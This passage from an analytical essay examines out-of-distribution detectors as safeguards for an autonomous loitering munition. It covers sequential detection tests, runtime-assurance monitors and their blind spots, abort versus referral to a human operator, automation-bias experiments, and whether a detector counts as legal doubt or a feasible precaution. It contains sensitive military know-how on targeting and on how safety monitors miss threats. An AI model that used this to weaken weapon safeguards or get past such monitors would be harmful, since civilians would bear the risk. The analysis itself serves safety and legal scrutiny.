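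Conformal prediction is more often used to produce a set of possible answers, such as {tank, truck}, that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The munition could then attack only if every answer in the set is a permitted target. But a harvester is none of the ten types, so no set can contain the right answer. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, and the set may come out as {howitzer}.

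Lin and colleagues use an adaptive version that drops the assumption about the data. After each prediction, it checks whether the truth fell inside the predicted range and adjusts the error level for the next one:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the developers' target error rate, δₜ is the level in use at step t, and γ is the size of the adjustments. The last term, eₜ, is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, so errors widen the next range. Over T steps, the average error rate stays within (max{δ₁, 1 − δ₁} + γ)/(Tγ) of the target, however the data change.

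That result is impressive for a car but discouraging for a munition. With a starting level and target of 5% and γ = 0.01, the average error rate after T steps is guaranteed to be within 96/T of the target. That is just under one percentage point after 10,000 steps and 9.6 points after 1,000. After 90 steps the limit is above 100%, so any error rate is possible. The method also needs feedback after each step on whether the munition was right, which isn't available for the identity of a vehicle, and the munition makes only one attack. Lin and colleagues assume that their monitor has error-free data on the obstacles around the car, whereas the munition may be unable to identify the object in front of it.

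### Evidence from successive frames

The munition's camera takes many images during an approach, so the detector doesn't have to decide on the basis of one. A CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, comes from factory quality control in the 1950s. It adds up how far each score exceeds an allowance k, never lets the sum fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit h:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + score − k)

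With k = 0.4 and h = 1, an approach to a harvester might go like this:

| Frame | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.1, alarm |

A single frame with a score of 0.9 in an otherwise ordinary approach would raise the sum to only 0.5, and the sum would then shrink again. But waiting for several frames delays the alarm. At ten frames a second and 50 metres per second, the munition travels 25 metres in five frames. If the developers double h to prevent more false alarms, a harvester whose scores average 0.6 triggers the alarm only after ten frames, or 50 metres. If trees hide the harvester until the last three frames, the alarm may not come at all, so the munition shouldn't be allowed to attack until the test has processed enough frames to raise an alarm.

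A martingale test treats detection as a bet against the assumption that every frame is familiar. The detector starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each frame by 0.5/√p, where p is the frame's conformal p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If familiar frames give independent p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bet is fair and the stake stays the same on average. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 to 1%, so an alarm set at 100 has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, even if the detector checks after every frame. Frames with p = 0.04 multiply the stake by 2.5, so six in a row trigger the alarm from a stake of 1.

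A long run of familiar frames shrinks the stake by about 18% per frame on average. After 100 of them, the stake would be so small that the detector would take far longer to raise the alarm if a harvester appeared. The developers would have to reset the stake for each new object, and the 1% limit would then apply to each object rather than to the whole flight.

Neither test makes frames independent. Suppose a tank has slightly unusual paint, and its first frame gets a p-value of 0.04. The next five frames show the same tank from almost the same angle, so they probably get about 0.04 too. By the sixth frame the stake has passed 100, and the munition breaks off the attack. If p-values stay constant through each approach, about 5% of familiar tanks cause a false alarm within six frames and about 10% within ten, although the false alarm rate is supposed to be at most 1%.

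Treating frames as independent also makes misses look far too rare. If the detector misses a harvester in 10% of frames, the chance of missing it in ten consecutive frames would be one in ten billion if the frames were independent, but it is still 10% if all ten look alike.

A sounder method is to treat the whole approach as one trial. The developers could record at least 99 approaches to different familiar vehicles, take the highest CUSUM value from each, and use these values as the calibration scores for a 1% false-alarm rate. This restores the guarantee, as long as the recorded approaches are exchangeable with those in the war. It requires many more test flights than calibrating on single images, and the guarantee still doesn't cover misses.

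Sequential tests may be more useful across a whole fleet. The National Academies mention dirty sensors and changing landscapes as causes of slow shifts that degrade a model. Every image may look normal, but summing the scores from thousands of recorded sightings can show that they are slowly rising and that the old calibration no longer holds.

### What the test guidance asks for

In the United States, the two guidebooks only give advice, but the Department of Defense's manual binds the armed services. Several of its requirements are relevant to a detector. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does when it leaves its expected performance envelope. They must also compare the test data with both the training data and the real operating environment. After fielding, they must support monitoring, for example with automated alert or disengage systems, and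 enable "timely detection of data drift".

The manual doesn't specify how many out-of-distribution samples the test set needs, how different they should be or how many a system may get wrong. Its stated purpose for them is to demonstrate robustness, which fits the tank in snow because a robust classifier labels it correctly. Testers would have to count alarms for the harvester, since no classifier with ten military classes can label it correctly, but the manual doesn't instruct them to do this.

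The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes runtime assurance, a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software that watches for anomalies and can put the system into a safe state. The guidebook accepts machine learning as one way to detect the anomalies. It also advises that once developers have validated the wrapper, weaker evidence can suffice for certification.

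This makes sense for a simple wrapper. If a position check reliably stops the munition at the edge of its area, testers need less proof that the navigation software never strays. An out-of-distribution detector is a much weaker basis for the same argument, because nobody can quantify how often it will miss in the field. If a programme tested its classifier less thoroughly because it had a detector, and had validated that detector only on cars and buses, the munition could be more dangerous over farmland than one with a properly tested classifier and no detector. The guidebook acknowledges that defining the safety boundary is a significant challenge and that the wrapper itself needs verification.

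It also expects testing to continue after a system enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. That is a reasonable way to find such failures in a delivery robot, but some of the munition's data would come from real attacks, and a camera destroyed on impact may leave no record of what the munition hit.

### Testing again after an update

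A software update can invalidate earlier test results. The autonomy guidebook reproduces the Pentagon weapons directive's rules for changes made after the first operational tests. Developers must appropriately verify and test any further change to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. They must use the best available methods, with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and identify any new operating states.

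An operating state is a mode such as "search", "dive" or "abort", and the state transition matrix lists what causes the weapon to switch between states. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require extra tests for each new or revised state. Changes to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

Raising the detector's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 could make it miss many more harvesters. The change adds no state and leaves the matrix looking the same, since an alarm still leads from "dive" to "abort". The general rule on safety features should still apply to the change if the programme has listed the detector as a critical safety feature.

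Retraining the classifier alters the features and logits from which many detectors compute their scores, so a threshold of 0.50 may then flag quite different inputs. Guglielmo and Masana found that a method that works well on one network can do worse than guessing on another. After any retraining, the developers would need to recalibrate the detector and measure its misses again. The manual requires test plans to specify when and how often models are trained, and which regression tests (checks that what used to work still does) follow.

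Repeated testing also uses up the test objects. If a detector misses a harvester in a test and the developers add harvesters to the training set, harvesters are no longer novel, and the testers have to find something else for the next test. At 300 new objects per update, monthly updates would require 3,600 a year to keep supporting a miss rate below 1%. The directive calls for developers to be able to reprogram a weapon rapidly on new data, and developers under pressure from the front will be tempted to reuse the old test set.

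## What happens after the alarm: abort or referral to a human

Runtime assurance, the "wrapper" in the Pentagon's guidebook, goes back to Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It lets engineers use complex software that they can't prove safe. A monitor tracks the system and, when the system gets too close to danger, switches control to a second controller that does less but is simple enough to test thoroughly.

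The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the harm. Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area, and the simple controller can only turn it away. With a sideways acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, it turns with a radius of 50²/30, or about 83 metres. If the switch takes half a second, the munition covers another 25 metres, so the monitor has to act at least 108 metres from the edge. If a human has to order the turn and needs ten seconds, the distance grows to about 580 metres.

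This works because the munition can measure its distance from the edge, and because turning back does little harm. When a harvester sets off the alarm, the munition has only an unfamiliarity score to act on, and it is less obvious what the simple controller should do.

### The air-taxi monitor

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind that the German Aerospace Center has flown. The monitor is meant for an air taxi that uses a camera and a neural network to look for people on its landing site. The air taxi must not land if the network finds anyone.

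The first part of the monitor checks whether the aircraft is between 20 and 50 metres above the ground, flying no faster than 10 metres per second, inside a fixed area and within 10 degrees of its normal camera angle. The team chose these limits using the available training data and engineering judgement. The second part computes each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and share of edge pixels, and compares these values with those of the training images. It can combine the four into one Mahalanobis distance, the measure described earlier for network features.

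If either part detects a problem, a switch marks the network's output as untrustworthy. The design then shows the pilot a warning light, a count of the images rejected in the last 30 seconds, and the camera image. In the planned system, the alarm would also disable the automatic landing and hand control to the pilot.

The team tested the software in October 2022 on a six-rotor drone, with mannequins in place of people. Twelve flights produced 6,993 images, of which the team labelled 587 by hand. On all the labelled images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. On the images taken within the limits for altitude, speed and camera angle, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

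That is a large gain, but it came from the first part of the monitor, which doesn't use the image. The network still missed 13% of the mannequins when every condition was met. To test the second part, the team covered the lens with three layers of adhesive tape. The share of edge pixels fell to 0.01 or less, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights, while the other three measures hardly changed. The monitor could therefore detect a badly blurred image, but a sharp, well-lit picture of a harvester would probably pass all four checks.

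The tests also did not include a takeover, because the team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. Torens and colleagues note that the standard they followed, ASTM F3269-21, leaves the user to decide when and how to switch. They also ask whether the network may take over again once conditions return to normal. Allowing this could make the system flip back and forth near a limit, but forbidding it could mean that one odd image ends the mission.

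### What a weapon can fall back on

After a false alarm, an air taxi can safely hover and look again, fly to another landing site or ask a pilot for help. Torens and colleagues warn that it could still run out of these options, for example if an attacker caused false alarms at many landing sites at once.

Deciding when to stop is already harder for cars. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency brake that relies on a laser, which can't tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. Stopping for every object would be too conservative to be practical. It can also be dangerous. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen gives the example of self-driving cars that brake hard for pigeons and get hit from behind.

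Whether a weapon should abort or refer to a human depends on how much time is left, where the munition can go and who would be hurt if it wrongly aborted. The times in this table assume a munition diving at 50 metres per second from 500 metres away, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second that detects its target from two kilometres, and a ship that can open fire on an equally fast missile at three kilometres.

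| | Loitering munition | Missile near its target | Ship's close-in gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left | Minutes while circling, 10 seconds in the dive | About 7 seconds | About 10 seconds |
| Last point to abort | Under a second before impact | Several seconds before impact | Before each burst |
| Where the munition goes | Back to circling, to a landing or to self-destruction | Another impact point, or it explodes in the air | Shells already fired fall into the sea |
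| Whom a wrong abort endangers | Anyone the real tank attacks later | Anyone the real target attacks later | The ship's crew, at once |

The loitering munition can abort most easily. If it dives at 45 degrees and can pull up with the same acceleration as in the earlier turn, it loses about 24 metres of height before it flies level. It can therefore abort until about 35 metres, or 0.7 seconds, before impact. The detector's delay adds to this distance. For example, the munition travels 25 metres in five frames.

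A fast missile usually can't circle and try again, so if it aborts, it has to hit somewhere else. With a sideways acceleration of 50 metres per second squared, it takes about 3.5 seconds to move its impact point by 300 metres. It would have to start turning about a kilometre from the target, and somebody would have to know that the new impact point is empty. There may be plenty of such places in open farmland but none in a town.

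The ship's gun is the opposite case, because the people it protects can die if it holds fire. Schraagen describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns from the 1970s that don't use AI. A human switches them on and sets limits for the speed and approach angle of targets. The gun then finds, tracks and shoots at anything within those limits, including friendly aircraft, while the crew supervise it and can physically disable it.

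Weapons have both fired at the wrong target and failed to fire at a real threat. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though the crew survived. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* while its Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died.

If a navy added an out-of-distribution detector to such a gun and made it hold fire after an alarm, the gun would also hold fire against new types of enemy missile, because they would be unfamiliar too. These are the threats that the navy knows least about, so abort is a poor default for this weapon. The crew would do better to limit the gun to the directions and speeds of real threats, and to switch it off when friendly aircraft are near.

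### Wave-off, self-destruction and live warheads

Several weapons can already abort. AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" for its Switchblade munitions, which lets the operator call off an attack and then choose the same target or another one. The Israeli Orbiter 1K, another loitering munition, can return and land with a parachute and an airbag if it finds no target.

The British-French cruise missile Storm Shadow comes closest to aborting automatically based on an image. Near its target, it compares the image from its infrared camera with a stored picture. If the two don't match and the risk of harming civilians is high, it can fly to a crash point instead. But planners prepare that picture for one target, so the missile's task is much narrower than that of the munition, which has to recognize any of ten vehicle types from any side.

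A munition that goes back to circling may approach the same harvester again. If the detector misses the harvester on 10% of approaches, and the approaches are independent, the chance that it misses at least once in five approaches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The munition therefore has to record where it aborted and keep away from that object, which is difficult if the object moves. Lives therefore depend on the answer to the question that Torens and colleagues ask about switching back.

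If the munition can't return after an abort, it can crash with its warhead unarmed, but this leaves explosives on the ground for civilians to find or the enemy to reuse. It can also blow itself up in the air, which avoids this but scatters fragments over anyone below. The land-based version of the Phalanx fires shells that self-destruct if they miss, because they would otherwise fall on people around the base.

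Self-destruction also fails sometimes. If each of the 585 alarms in the previous section's example led to self-destruction and the mechanism failed in 5% of cases, about 29 live warheads would remain on the ground. A munition that can return and land safely avoids most of this risk, but the parachute and the battery power for the return flight leave less room for explosives and less time over the target. The troops who launched it must also be willing to pick up an armed munition that has just signaled a problem.

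### The steps of a referral

A referral takes more time than an abort and depends on more parts. For the munition it might go like this:

1. The alarm sounds during the dive. The munition pulls up and circles, because ten seconds would not be enough for the remaining steps.
2. It sends an image of the object. A 100-kilobyte image takes 0.8 seconds over a link that carries a megabit per second, and 16 seconds over one that carries 50 kilobits.
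3. The operator notices the message and opens it, which may take a few seconds, or much longer if other munitions are sending referrals too.
4. The operator judges the image, and may ask for a view from another side or check a map and recent reports.
5. The reply travels back. If it permits the attack, the munition finds the vehicle again and resumes its dive.

While the munition waits for the operator's reply, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 300 metres in half a minute, and a second vehicle may drive up. The operator's permission applies only to the vehicle in the picture. If the munition has lost track of that vehicle, software has to determine whether the vehicle now in view is the same one, and the classifier has already proved unreliable for this object.

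Image quality limits the fourth step. If the link carries only small, heavily compressed pictures, the white flag or the unloading pipe that would settle the matter may not be visible. Sending a better picture takes longer and gives the enemy more time to locate the transmitter.

### When nobody can answer

In Ukraine, a munition often has no reliable link to its operator. The British analysts Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and named Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. Both armies have since used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Such a drone could still refer a decision to a human, but the cable limits its range and movement.

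The other answer to jamming is to let the weapon finish the job alone. Just Security gives several examples besides the V2U:

- Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a target that an operator had selected even after the link broke.
- In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their course, find the targets and explode on impact without a radio signal.
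- A United Nations report of 2021 described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link to the operator. The manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously.

In the first two cases, a human had chosen the target or target group before the link could fail, so fewer decisions remained to refer. The munition over the farmland chooses its own target after launch. An army that buys it because of jamming will most need referrals where jamming is most likely to block them.

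Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the munition does if no answer comes. The next table uses the same example, with alarms for 90 of the 100 novel objects and for 495 familiar vehicles. It assumes that an operator who receives the referral judges 90% of each group correctly.

| After an alarm | Novel objects attacked | Attacks on familiar vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Always abort | 10 | 495 |
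| Refer, with a link that always works | 19 | 50 |
| Refer, link works half the time, otherwise abort | 15 | 272 |
| Refer, link works half the time, otherwise continue | 60 | 25 |
| Always continue | 100 | 0 |

If the weapon aborts by default when it can't reach the operator, a broken link is slightly safer for unfamiliar objects than one that always works, because the operator also makes mistakes and may approve an attack on them. Aborting is therefore better if the only aim is to protect unfamiliar objects. The main benefit of referral is that the operator can approve attacks on real tanks that the weapon would otherwise have aborted.

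With the link down half the time, changing the default from continue to abort spares 45 novel objects and loses about 248 attacks, or between five and six for each object spared. When the developers chose this threshold, they were willing to accept 58 needless alarms to prevent one miss. By their own standard, abort is clearly the better default. It also fits the Pentagon's directive, which requires a weapon outside its set limits to obtain an operator's input or terminate.

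However, if an alarm plus a broken link always stops the attack, the enemy can stop it by jamming the link and making its tanks look strange. Crews already weld metal cages onto tanks to protect them from drones, and these cages might set off the alarm unintentionally. The false-alarm rate could then rise from 5% to nearly 100%, and the calculation above would no longer hold. A commander who sees every munition turn away from tanks will want to switch the detector off.

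The default could depend on the mission. Continuing after an alarm might be defensible over a desert with no civilians for many kilometres, but would not be over farmland at harvest time. However, the commander would have to choose the default before anyone has seen the object, and the quality of that choice would depend on how well the commander knows who is in the area.

### What people do with a referred image

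A referral also assumes that the human will judge the image better than the classifier did. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An AI model classified each photograph as containing an animal or not, and deferred to a human when its score fell into an uncertain range.

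The experimenters recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs that the model had deferred to a human. Twenty came with no message, twenty with a note that the model had deferred, twenty with the model's prediction, and twenty with both the note and the prediction. The experimenters chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half of them.

| Message with the photograph | Share of correct answers |
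|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "The model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

The last two values follow from the averages in the paper. Telling people that the model had deferred helped a little, perhaps because they then expected a hard photograph and looked more carefully. Showing them the model's prediction made them less accurate overall. When the prediction was wrong and they weren't told that the model had deferred, people were right only 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other three conditions. A correct prediction improved their accuracy by about five points, too little to make up for this.

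The munition's message should therefore probably read "unfamiliar object" and leave out the classifier's answer, such as "howitzer, 78%". The operator could see that answer after giving their own.

A bigger worry is that all four numbers are low, given that guessing would get 50%. The people and the model tended to find the same photographs difficult. People who weren't shown a prediction correctly judged 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. If the munition's operators were right only 60% of the time, they would approve attacks on 36 of the 90 flagged novel objects instead of 9.

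This may be too pessimistic for the harvester. The animals in the photographs were far away or half hidden, so the task resembles identifying a tank in fog. The classifier has difficulty with a harvester even in a clear picture because it was not trained on harvesters, but most people know what one is. Bondi and colleagues also expect the results to vary with the images and the people. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the deferral note, but the messages affected each of them somewhat differently.

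### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Air defence has examples of both. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to an automated identification error and partly to crews' habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

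Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person looked at ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. Most of the time they then got advice, randomly right or wrong, labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could keep or change their first answer.

People changed 23% of their answers after getting advice, even though they had already committed to them. With advice from the algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a moderate amount and 16% for those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more easily influenced by the algorithm before further training makes them less so. Some of the advice was right, so these figures measure how much the algorithm influenced people,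 not how often it misled them.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later examined wrong advice separately. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, wrong advice from the algorithm changed an estimated 8.3% of the cadets' answers and 18.2% of the comparison group's.

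This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and AI became far more familiar in between. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52%, although the estimate adjusts for this. None of them had to judge the blurred images under fire. The cadets did rightly consider how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested. That description made almost no difference to the public.

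The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this is weak evidence of aversion. It describes these as trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, yet the public's total of 1,592 trials is about the number expected for all the easy rounds with advice from the algorithm (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560). The 45% may therefore include many people who kept an answer that the algorithm had agreed with.

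Neither experiment could measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The munition's design causes these errors, because the operator sees only the objects that raise an alarm. Even a perfectly alert operator can't save a harvester that the detector has missed.

### Too many false alarms

When 495 of the 585 referrals are false alarms, an operator who approves every referral without looking is right 85% of the time but attacks all 90 of the flagged novel objects. Few operators would start out doing this, but they could easily fall into the habit after a few weeks of seeing mostly tanks.

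In experiments, James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people answer alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. If the munition aborts by default, an operator who ignores a referral does no harm to the harvester. The danger is that the operator will approve an attack too quickly, so the controls should make approving an attack take more effort than declining it.

Even a monitor for a simple problem can produce many false alarms. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor built for a Renault factory, where an AI model inspects photographs of welds. The monitor warns if a photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model. A French state testing laboratory tried it on 11,000 images. The monitor caught between 90% and 100% of the badly disturbed images, depending on the kind of disturbance, but between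 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. The test does not show how the factory's inspectors reacted to the monitor.

Renault had already worried that its inspectors would lose attention, because nearly all of the welds are good. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that similarly found people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. So a very accurate system gives operators little reason to stay alert, though frequent false alarms wear them out.

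The factory also has a protection that the munition lacks. Kaakai and Raffi assume that engineers have designed the rest of the system to catch a single wrong prediction before it causes a disaster, so they worry more about errors that persist. With the munition, one wrong label and one missed alarm are enough to cause a disaster.

Because real threats are rare, airports insert pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags so that screeners regularly have something to find. An army could similarly mix practice referrals with known answers into the real ones. This would keep operators from getting used to seeing one tank after another, and it would show how often each operator is wrong.

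### Learning to defer

Those records could also help decide which images to refer. An ordinary threshold depends only on the machine's uncertainty. Learning to defer, a method researchers have worked on since about 2017, also uses an estimate of how well a human would do on the same image. If fog hides a vehicle so well that the operator could only guess, referral gains nothing and the munition might as well abort.

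Bondi and colleagues used a simple rule to decide which wildlife photographs to refer to a human. Using the model's scores, volunteers' answers and the correct answers for many photographs, they searched for the range of scores in which referral raised overall accuracy most, within a limit on the number of referrals. In a test set of about 150,000 photographs, the rule referred 1,297. The model was correct on 97.8% of the photographs that were not referred, and would have been correct on only 57.7% of those that were.

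More advanced versions train the classifier and the referral rule together. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a well-known method in 2020, which gives the network one extra output, "defer", next to its ordinary classes. For an image x with the true class y, the training penalty is:

−log p_y(x) − [human correct] × log p_defer(x)

The bracket is 1 if the human labelled this training image correctly and 0 otherwise. Raising the probability of "defer" therefore lowers the network's penalty on images that the human gets right, but it takes probability away from the ordinary classes. With enough data, "defer" gets the highest probability whenever the human is more likely to be right than the classifier's best guess.

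Suppose that, for some kind of image, the best class is right 70% of the time and the human is right 90% of the time. The penalty is then lowest when the network gives that class 0.7/1.9, or 37%, and "defer" 0.9/1.9, or 47%. Because "defer" has the higher value, the network refers the image to the human. If the human were right only 60% of the time, the values would be 44% and 38%, and the network would answer without the human. For a weapon, the developers would have to add aborting as an option and change the rule to penalize an attack on a civilian far more than a lost target.

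The method requires many records of human answers. To measure an operator's accuracy to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the army needs up to about 385 images. Measuring it separately for ten vehicle types in four kinds of weather could take more than 15,000. The answers also have to come from people working under realistic conditions. The wildlife volunteers whose answers were used in the rule didn't know they were working with an AI, and the experiment showed that a single line of text about the model changes how well people do. The accuracy of an operator working at four in the morning, with a poor link and three other referrals waiting, may differ from the records by much more.

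Learning to defer also can't replace the detector, because the network learns when to output "defer" from its training images. If those images include no harvesters, the network hasn't been trained to defer on one. If the developers added harvesters and operators' answers to them, they would again have to guess which objects the munition will meet.

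## Whether the detector can count as a legal safeguard

Suppose the detector flags the harvester as unfamiliar, jamming blocks the referral to a human, and the munition attacks anyway because its developers set it to continue by default. A lawyer for the driver's family could argue that the flag amounted to legal doubt and that the attack should have stopped. If the munition had no detector, the lawyer could argue that the army had skipped a feasible precaution. The army's lawyers might also cite a detector to justify approving a munition whose classifier could not be trusted on its own.

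### An alarm as legal doubt

The argument for counting the detector as a legal safeguard assumes that the rules on doubt cover something only a machine has registered, and that an unfamiliar image is evidence that the target is civilian.

The obvious objection is that a machine can't doubt anything. According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, and a weapon can't have obligations. A detector score of 0.62, computed on board a few seconds before the weapon explodes, would then not count as doubt, because no person held it.

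In a 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, the ICRC wrote that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies primarily to those who carry it out. For example, a pilot who sees a red cross on the roof of the target has to turn away. Once a munition is flying without a communications link, nobody is in the pilot's position. It would be odd if the duty lapsed for that reason. A commander who ordered an observer not to report civilians could hardly claim afterwards that no civilians had become apparent. The duty more plausibly falls on the people who decided beforehand what the detector's alarm would trigger.

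The people who chose the default can know what an alarm usually means, even though they can't know about this particular harvester. The table uses the made-up detector from the discussion of thresholds, which catches 90% of novel objects and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar vehicles. The table also assumes that four in five novel objects are civilian and that every familiar vehicle is a lawful target.

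| Share of objects that are novel | Chance of a civilian target before the detector runs | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8% | 53% | 0.9% |

In the middle row, the chance that the target is civilian rises from under 1% to 12% after an alarm. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt, and the target is still much more likely to be lawful than not. But if an observer reported that one in eight of the vehicles ahead were civilian, most people would expect the commander to check again before opening fire.

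In 2003, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar standard when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonable person with the attacker's information could have believed that the victim was a combatant. An alarm from the detector is part of that information, but so is everything else the commander knows about the district. The same alarm means a 1.4% chance of a civilian target in an almost empty area and a 53% chance over busy farmland, so no rule could give every alarm the same legal weight.

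An alarm alone therefore seems too weak to make it "apparent" that the attack must stop, except perhaps in the last row. It works better as a reason to verify the target again. If an operator then looks at the image and sees a harvester, the facts are apparent to a person and the attack has to stop. If nobody can look, the doubt remains, and a default of "continue" puts the risk on the driver.

The assumption that unfamiliar vehicles are civilian is also weak. The detector can flag a tank in snow even though the tank is clearly military, and it may not flag a farmer's old army truck. An army therefore couldn't treat the absence of a flag as proof that there was no doubt about a vehicle's status. The low figures in the table's last column depend on the assumption that every familiar vehicle is a lawful target.

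### Whether software can hold back when in doubt

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in 2007 to build the rules into the weapon. His "ethical governor" sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The robot's software describes the situation in the terms that the rules use, such as the type of target and what is near it.
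2. The governor checks a list of prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
3. It checks whether the robot's orders positively require the attack, and blocks it if they don't.
4. It estimates the damage to the surroundings for different weapons and release points. It then picks an acceptable combination, or blocks the attack if there is none.

Arkin and two colleagues tested this in a simulation in 2009. A drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because strikes near cultural property were prohibited. They based the scene on a 2006 case in Afghanistan in which American forces held their fire.

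The governor could do this because the cemetery's location was already stored in the software. Harvesters move, so nobody can give the munition a map of them in advance. If its classifier labels a harvester as a howitzer, the governor will correctly apply its rules to a false identification. An out-of-distribution detector could partly address this problem, because the developers could add a rule that prohibits an attack when the detector raises an alarm.

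Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both lawyers at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that developers could in principle program a threshold of doubt. They defined legal doubt as the amount that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They acknowledged that the software would have to measure doubt precisely and take account of the particular situation, which would be difficult. An unfamiliarity score does neither. As the table shows, the same score can justify very different amounts of doubt, and the munition would need information about the district to determine which amount applies.

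*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, rejects the idea for attacks on people. It gives the example of a frightened mother who runs towards her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand her fear and the children's game, while a robot might detect only a person running and two armed figures.

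The example of the mother is persuasive, but it is about people's intentions, and an unfamiliarity score would be almost no help in judging those. If the training set contained thousands of running people, the score would be low whether she was attacking the soldier or fetching her children. Software has a better chance with a harvester, because anyone can see from its shape that it is civilian. A program can compare a number with a threshold, but the disagreement is about whether the number measures what the law means by doubt. An unfamiliarity score does so only for some objects.

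### A detector as a feasible precaution

The argument that an army has to use a detector is stronger. It requires only that a detector is available, that it spares some civilians, and that the army can afford it. The army doesn't have to believe the detector works perfectly, because commanders take imperfect precautions all the time.

The army's best objection is the number of attacks it would lose. In the earlier example with 10,000 candidate engagements, a weapon that aborts whenever the detector flags an object spares 90 novel objects but also gives up attacks on 495 familiar vehicles. Some of those vehicles will go on to shell the army's soldiers. What is "feasible" depends partly on military considerations, so a commander could argue that giving up this many attacks is not feasible.

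That may be a good reason to set a different threshold, or to refer alarms to an operator whenever the link works, but not to go without a detector everywhere. Over a desert where only 0.1% of objects are novel, the same settings would spare 9 novel objects but also stop about 500 other attacks, and the commander could reasonably leave the detector off. Over farmland where 10% are novel, they would spare 900 and stop 450 other attacks. The duty is therefore likely to vary from mission to mission, even for the same munition.

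It also matters whether the army already has the detector. Most military lawyers deny that states have a general duty to buy precision weapons, or to use the ones they have in every attack. They would probably say the same about detectors. A commander whose munition already carries one is in a different position, because the only drawback of switching it on is that some attacks will be lost.

A state that avoids this duty by never developing a detector must still do everything feasible to verify its targets, so the duty disadvantages the careful state less than it seems to. Without a detector, a state needs another method, such as having a human approve each target or attacking only in an area that civilians have left. If it has no such method, it can lawfully launch in fewer places.

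All of this assumes the detector works on the objects in question. Lee and Kim's radar detector caught most of one group of unknown vehicles and missed nearly all of another. If commanders can't tell which result to expect, they can't say whether using the detector is a precaution or only makes them forgo attacks.

### Comparison with human error

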